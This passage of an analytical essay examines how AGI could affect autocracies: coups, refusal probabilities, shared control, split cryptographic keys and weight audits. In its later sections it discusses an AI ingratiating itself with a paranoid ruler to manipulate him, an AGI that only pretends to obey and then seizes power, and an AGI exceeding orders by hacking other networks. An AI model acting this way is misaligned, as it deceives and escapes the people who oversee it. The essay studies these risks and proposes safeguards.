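Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, also worry about officials losing their discretion. They think AGI could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to ignore its society, or could allow private groups that have it to make the state irrelevant. The second outcome seems more likely in a poor personalist state than in China, because such a state would have few chips and weak institutions.

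*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026) suggests that AI could make coups less likely by giving autocrats a military advantage, which seems to contradict Davidson and his co-authors. Both could be right, depending on whether the ruler or the plotters get the better system first. But von Knebel mostly discusses citizens' revolts and governments' need for mass armies, so his claim about coups is more conjecture than finding.

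### How much one refusal matters

Suppose that an order needs n people to carry it out, and that each refuses with a probability of 0.1, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is

$$1-0.9^{\,n}$$

The 10% is invented, but the formula shows how quickly the ruler's difficulty grows with the number of people he needs. The middle column of the table gives the results.

| People needed | Chance of at least one refusal, if they decide independently | Chance if refusals depend on how secure the ruler looks |
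|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 7 | 52% | 22% |
| 25 | 93% | 46% |

In practice, people's decisions to refuse an order depend on one another, because those who receive the same order hear the same rumours and watch what the others do. A soldier who refuses alone may be executed, but if his whole garrison refuses, he may soon be on the winning side. Davidson and his co-authors make a similar point about established democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the constitution partly because they expect other soldiers to do so.

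The last column allows for this with a simple model. Nine times out of ten the ruler looks secure, and each person refuses with a probability of 2%. The other time he looks weak, and each refuses with a probability of 82%. The average is still 10%. The chance that at least one of 25 people refuses is about half what it would be if they decided independently, but the chance that more than half refuse together rises from less than one in a million to about 10%. The ruler can replace one officer who refuses, as the Soviet plotters of 1953 did when the first marshal they approached turned them down, but he can't quickly replace a whole garrison.

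An AGI that needed only one operator would reduce the chance of a refusal from 93% or 46% to 10%. But if the ruler looked weak, the chance would be 82%. The ruler could avoid this risk only by giving the AGI orders himself. He would then have to understand the system well enough to use it in a crisis, which few of the rulers described here could have done.

### Whether shared control would last

A person who can do everything with an AGI no longer needs the allies who helped him get it. Davidson et al. point out that someone who seized power with human supporters could later replace them with AI, including his closest allies. By this argument, any group that held an AGI would soon come under one man, because control would pass to whoever had access to the system. That man might not be the original leader, since a project chief or a security minister could take control first.

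The pace of events could have the same effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the past century's events compressed into a decade. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. By contrast, Argentina's junta took months over some bills. If AI sped up events this much, a party leadership or a junta would probably have to let one member decide, or give the machine standing orders.

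The opposite prediction is that colleagues would see the danger and insist on shared control, or stop the project. Ruling groups have done similar things before. Beria's colleagues arrested him and then put the political police under a committee. Argentina's commanders divided the ministries between their services before the coup. Davidson and his co-authors hope that people who don't know who would end up in control will all support safeguards. That fits three commanders of roughly equal standing fairly well, but not a strongman's clique, whose members know who would end up in control.

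Colleagues might still accept a large risk. Suppose that a place in a shared leadership is worth 8 to one of them without an AGI and 10 with one, and that a place under a leader who has captured the AGI is worth 3. If c is the chance of capture, he supports the project when

$$10(1-c)+3c > 8$$

which means when c is below about 29%. If he expects a foreign rival to build an AGI anyway, going without is worth less to him, say 6. He would then accept a risk of up to 57%. Fear of a rival state could therefore lead sensible people to approve a project that would probably end their own power.

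A ruler's colleagues have the most influence before the AGI works, when the danger is still hypothetical. Afterwards, as in Svolik's model, they may not notice a power grab until it is too late to resist. In 2005, Hu Jintao's colleagues might have been able to insist on shared access, because each ran his own policy area and several had patrons other than Hu, but Xi Jinping's colleagues would have to ask him for it.

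### Splitting the keys

Colleagues who wanted to share control could do so in several ways. Davidson and his co-authors suggest two for autonomous weapons. Each officer could command a small group of machines, so a general would still need human subordinates to use a large force. Alternatively, a large force could act only with several people's approval, with more approvals required for bigger decisions and perhaps a court that could veto illegal orders. Officers would probably prefer the first method because it keeps their jobs and their chain of command. The court's veto would do little to restrain a ruler who appointed the judges.

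When an order needs joint approval, the voting rule matters more than the number of people. Suppose five people hold keys and each independently refuses an improper order with a probability of 0.1. Requiring all five to approve stops the order 41% of the time, while requiring any three stops it less than 1% of the time. If the ruler appoints his own men and each refuses with a probability of 0.01, even requiring all five stops the order only 5% of the time.

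Engineers can split a cryptographic key among five people so that unlocking a system takes any three of them. This protects the stored weights, but the chips normally have to use the unlocked weights while the system is running, so whoever controls the building might be able to copy them. The keys would also have to cover retraining, standing orders and the division of computing power, since a leader who could change any of these alone would hardly need the others' consent for anything else. A ruler with soldiers can also arrest the keyholders. If a single death could lock everyone out for good, the group would want an emergency procedure, and that procedure would be the obvious way to get around the shared keys.

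Auditing the training would help guard against hidden loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors recommend having different teams control different stages of development, with several people checking all the code. They also suggest computing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and storing it in several places. In a junta, each service could keep a copy of the fingerprint and check the weights against it every morning. A match would show that nobody had altered the weights since the fingerprint was made, but not that they were free of hidden loyalties at that point.

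A party would find it easier than a junta to staff such audits, because it has organisations that investigate officials. But in China those investigators now depend on Xi. A strongman could order audits for his own protection, but nobody could use them to check him. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They hope that some leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy, and that safeguards would make it harder. That hope is more plausible for a party leader who still has to persuade colleagues than for a ruler who already controls every appointment.

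### Harari's argument about suspicious rulers

All of this assumes that the AGI would do what its controller wanted. Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, made the same assumption in his 2018 essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, writing that people should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel".

Harari's later book *Nexus*, by contrast, describes dictators as probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *Nexus*). In a passage reposted by Newwz Space, he writes that an AI could most easily seize power by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". A ruler who makes every decision himself is a single target, and whoever controls the information he receives can influence all of his decisions. In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari contrasts this with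 the United States, where an AI that had learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

Suspicion makes a ruler easier for an AI to manipulate because he has nobody he trusts to check its account. He distrusts his ministers and generals, who might want his job, while the AI has no family or troops and doesn't appear to have ambitions. Saddam couldn't tell which of his rival agencies to believe about the nuclear programme, and he might have welcomed an adviser that seemed to belong to none of them.

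Tiberius, who ruled Rome from AD 14 to 37, retired to the island of Capri and relied on Sejanus, the commander of his guards, for much of what he knew about the capital. He had Sejanus executed in AD 31. The historian Josephus wrote that Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia had warned him in a letter that Sejanus was plotting against him. If so, Tiberius was saved by a source of information that Sejanus didn't control. A ruler whose AGI read and sorted all his messages might never see such a letter.

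Several rulers are harder to deceive than one only if they have separate sources of information. If all seven members of a Standing Committee read briefings from the same AGI, they would have only one source. Beria's colleagues resented the police reports he circulated, partly because the reports were hard to check. Argentina's armed services shared no intelligence, which did a great deal of harm but would also have made it difficult for a single system to mislead all three commanders.

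A reviewer of Harari's *Nexus* on barcelona.cat, Barcelona's city website, objects that AI remains a tool whose goals people set, and that Harari credits it with intentions it doesn't have. This counts against the idea of an AI that wants to rule, but an AI could manipulate a ruler without wanting power. If engineers trained it to give answers the ruler approved of, it might learn to confirm his suspicions, and he would then purge people based on his own opinions repeated back to him.

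### Whether an AGI would obey

Davidson and his co-authors also consider an AGI that only pretends to obey. Someone could use it to stage a coup, which might succeed until the system took power for itself. The danger comes mainly from systems that seem reliable, because people would be less likely to use an obviously disobedient one. Davidson and his co-authors suggest giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. In an autocracy, whoever held that switch could also disable the ruler's weapons.

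An AGI could also exceed its orders while trying to carry them out. Even if it pursued only goals that people had set, as the Barcelona reviewer says, it might choose means that nobody had approved. Developers would find this hard to rule out. Davidson and his co-authors point out that laws, norms and instructions often conflict, and that a system may not know enough about a situation to judge whether an action is legal.

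For a ruler, an AGI that overreached could be as dangerous as one that refused orders. An AGI told to find plotters might break into the network of an ally or a nuclear power, and the other government would assume the ruler had ordered it. Splitting the keys wouldn't prevent this, because keys only limit the people who give orders, and nobody would have ordered the break-in. Systems from different developers could monitor each other, as Davidson and his co-authors suggest, but a state with a single project would have only copies of one system, which would probably share its faults. Engineers who noticed the break-in might not dare to report it, as in Iraq, and the ruler might first hear of it from the government his AGI had attacked.

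An AGI that went too far in looking for plotters might still obey orders to arrest or kill them. Refusals to carry out such orders have restrained rulers in the past.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people with threats and appeals to loyalty, and neither works on an AI agent, which can't be imprisoned and can only imitate devotion to the party. But a ruler needs the system to behave predictably, not to be sincerely devoted, and he could still switch it off, retrain it or punish the engineers. Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that can move elsewhere or multiply quickly, because switching off one copy would not be enough. Veitch, a legal scholar, argues from the nature of the technology and does not test his claim.
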